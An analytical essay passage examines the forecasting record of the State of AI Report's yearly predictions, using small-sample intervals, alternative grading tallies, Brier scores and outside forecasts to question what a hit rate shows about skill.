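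## The hit rate and what it can show

Hogarth and Benaich gave four of their six predictions a "Yes", so their strict hit rate is 67%. Counting the one "Sort of" as half a hit gives 4.5 out of 6, or 75%, which is the figure on the State of AI Report website. With only six predictions, changing one "Yes" to anything else lowers the strict rate by about 17 percentage points.

A Wilson interval, which suits small samples, shows how wide the uncertainty is. For a hit rate p over n predictions, the ends of the interval are

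(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 4/6 and n = 6, this comes to 60% plus or minus 30%. The underlying success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%, so a forecaster who is usually wrong and one who is nearly always right could both have got this result.

The calculation assumes that every prediction had the same chance of success, that the outcomes were independent, and that the grades are correct. Unequal chances would by themselves make the interval slightly too wide, while predictions that tend to succeed or fail together would make it too narrow. Wrong grades are the bigger worry because the interval doesn't account for them.

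### Lenient and strict tallies

The table compares the official grades with two alternatives. The lenient reading counts a prediction as correct if any example literally fits its shortened wording. The strict reading requires every condition of the full wording to hold, but allows evidence that Hogarth and Benaich did not cite.

| Prediction | Lenient | Official | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up funding | Yes | Yes | Sort of |
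| Self-driving miles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private data | Yes | Yes | Sort of |
| AI degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum start-ups | Sort of | Sort of | Sort of |
| Company governance | Yes | No | No |
| **Strict hit rate** | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| **Half-credit rate** | 92% | 75% | 58% |

Only three grades differ between the lenient and strict columns, but they lower the hit rate by 50 percentage points. The half-credit rate falls less because a doubtful "Yes" usually becomes a "Sort of", which still earns half credit. If the governance prediction also got a "Sort of", which would be consistent with the quantum grade, the strict half-credit rate would be 67%.

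A stricter test would use only the evidence on the scorecard. All four "Yes" grades would then be open to doubt, since the self-driving figures covered only California and only one of the four universities matched the prediction about degrees.

### Why 2019 has the highest rate

The 2019 list has the highest hit rate of any year by either measure. The State of AI Report website gives the grades and half-credit rates below, and the strict rates follow from the grades.

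| List | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

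Chance alone could produce this lead. If each of the 69 predictions had a 48% chance of a hit, a list of six would get four or more hits about 31% of the time, and at least one of the eight lists would reach a two-thirds hit rate about 77% of the time. The 2019 list is also the shortest, and short lists are the most likely to have extreme rates. With "Sort of" counted as half a hit, changing one of its "Yes" grades to "Sort of" would put the 2020 list ahead.

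Lenient grading probably raised the 2019 hit rate too. If the start-up and private-data predictions are counted as partials, the 2019 list scores 58%, almost the same as the average for all years. That comparison is a little unfair to 2019, because other lists also contain generous grades. In 2021 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, then 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They graded this a hit in the State of AI Report scorecard because Google's MaxViT "almost matched" it. MaxViT missed both targets, with 89.53% accuracy and about a fifth of the parameters.

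The subjects may also have been easier. Half of the 2018 predictions were about geopolitics, investment or hardware, the areas with the lowest scores on the website for the lists up to 2024 (38%, 38% and 44%). None of the 2019 predictions has those labels, although the start-up prediction was about investment and the quantum prediction was partly about hardware. Three of the six are labelled industry, the area with the highest score (75%). But the comparison is partly circular, because they supplied three of the seven industry hits. If two of them had been scored as partial hits, the industry score would fall to 65%, just above the 63% for research.

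A prediction that little will change is easy to get right. At least five of the 69 were of this kind, including the one about self-driving miles and a 2024 prediction that Nvidia's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position. Four of the five were hits and one was a partial. Only one of them was on the 2019 list, which still scores 70% without it.

The person grading has also changed. Benaich and Hogarth graded the lists from 2018 to 2021, which scored 53% strictly and 58% with half credit. Benaich alone graded the next four, which scored 44% and 56%. The half-credit rates are nearly equal because Benaich marked 10 of 39 predictions partly correct, compared with 3 of 30 before. Half credit is therefore fairer for comparing early and late lists, though it cannot correct for differences in the predictions' difficulty.

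### Why a hit rate does not measure skill

Whether four hits out of six is impressive depends on how likely the predictions were. If an informed outsider would have given each a 90% chance, four hits would be a poor result, because the expected number is 5.4 and a forecaster would get four or fewer only about 11% of the time. If the outsider would have given each a 30% chance, four hits would be excellent, because the expected number is 1.8 and a forecaster would get four or more only about 7% of the time.

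Stating probabilities would solve much of this problem. The Brier score, a standard measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower is better, so if an event happens, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. Over many predictions, people who are confident only when they have reason to be get better average scores. To show skill, Benaich and Hogarth would also need to beat other people's forecasts of the same events.

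*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI could compare these groups because all the forecasters had answered the same survey. The 2019 list's grades alone are not enough for such a comparison.

Outside forecasts exist for the next list. In November 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked how many of the eight 2020 predictions the authors would judge true. *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) gives a median of about 4 from 31 forecasters, with the middle half of their combined forecast between 3.02 and 4.95. The authors judged five true, slightly more than the forecasters expected.

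But the question was about the authors' grades, so it tests how well people forecast those grades, not how well anyone forecast events. Someone who expected generous grading had a reason to give a higher number, whatever they thought would happen in AI. For example, one of the five hits was the prediction that "the first 10 trillion parameter model" would appear. The evidence was that Microsoft had demonstrated training models of up to 32 trillion parameters, but showing that software can handle a model that large is arguably not the same as finishing one. A "No" would have lowered the total to four, the number the forecasters expected.

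Even outside probabilities can leave the benchmark uncertain. In 2025 Benaich predicted that a Chinese lab would take first place on a major leaderboard of AI models, and he later graded the prediction a hit. Soon after it came out, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave it a 34% chance, while an estimate from OpenAI's model GPT-5 Pro was 74%. Whether the hit looks impressive or fairly routine depends on which estimate is used.

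### The authors' defence

Against the charge that its self-grading is generous, the State of AI Report website says that every verdict has a public justification. The MaxViT grade shows why this is useful, because the evidence line contains the numbers that contradict the verdict. But a reader still has to notice the contradiction, and publishing a justification does not correct the hit rate.

Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* reported a score of 5 out of 10 for the 2024 predictions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, thought that several of the "No" grades were borderline and that a score of seven or eight would have been acceptable. The website now shows five hits and two partials for those predictions, so counting both partials as hits would give seven. This is some evidence that Benaich does not generally grade his own predictions too generously, but he gave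 these grades five years after the 2020 scorecard.

The grading rules may also have become stricter. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article for the Korean site Prism Agenda, Lee (2026) writes that the 2026 report commits to grading a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest. Most of the report's verdicts fit that rule. For example, Benaich had predicted that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against such laws, but there was no matching court ruling, so the prediction was graded as partial.

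One of the two hits matches its prediction less well. Benaich had predicted that a major lab would return to releasing its best models openly "to win over the current US administration". The State of AI Report scorecard cites open models from Poolside and Nvidia, a commitment from Reflection, and major labs' support for open models in the United States. This is evidence of open releases, but it is little evidence of why the companies made them. The private-data grade from 2020 has the same weakness.

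Grading every condition also requires waiting until every condition can be checked. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, graded the data-centre prediction as partial on 8 October, before the November elections that it was partly about. In 2021, by contrast, Benaich and Hogarth gave a hit to their prediction that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, although the deal was still under investigation. That grade proved correct when Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022.

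The authors also promise on the website never to edit a prediction's original wording after publication. The 2019 wording is intact there, but the 2024 report broadened a prediction from 2023. That prediction originally required a large AI company to acquire a maker of chips for running AI models, and the new wording is "acquires or builds". The website discloses the change in a note but displays the broader wording as the prediction. The cited evidence includes companies building their own chips but no acquisition, so the edit probably turned a miss into a hit.

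Fixed wording helps only if people can agree on what it means. The last of the nine predictions for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but the prediction gives no definition. Lee rates four of the other eight as easy to grade, two as moderately difficult and two as hard, and calls this one impossible to grade. Lee contrasts it with Benaich's prediction that AI shopping agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. People did begin to shop through agents, but the threshold made it clear that the prediction had failed.

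Benaich and Hogarth's most important argument is that most of their predictions are about unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong benchmark. GPT-5 Pro's forecast supports this for the 2025 list: it was that only 3.1 of the ten predictions would come true. Benaich got two full hits, or 4.5 with half credit. But the Metaculus forecasters expected about half of the 2020 list to earn a "Yes", which is close to the rate of a coin flip.

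The argument is weak for 2019 because the predictions about degrees and private data described developments already under way, and the funding threshold was low. The two most demanding predictions, about quantum start-ups and company governance, were the only two that did not get a "Yes". The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* presents eleven predictions as important because they anticipated a change in AI. None is from the 2019 list, which suggests something similar.
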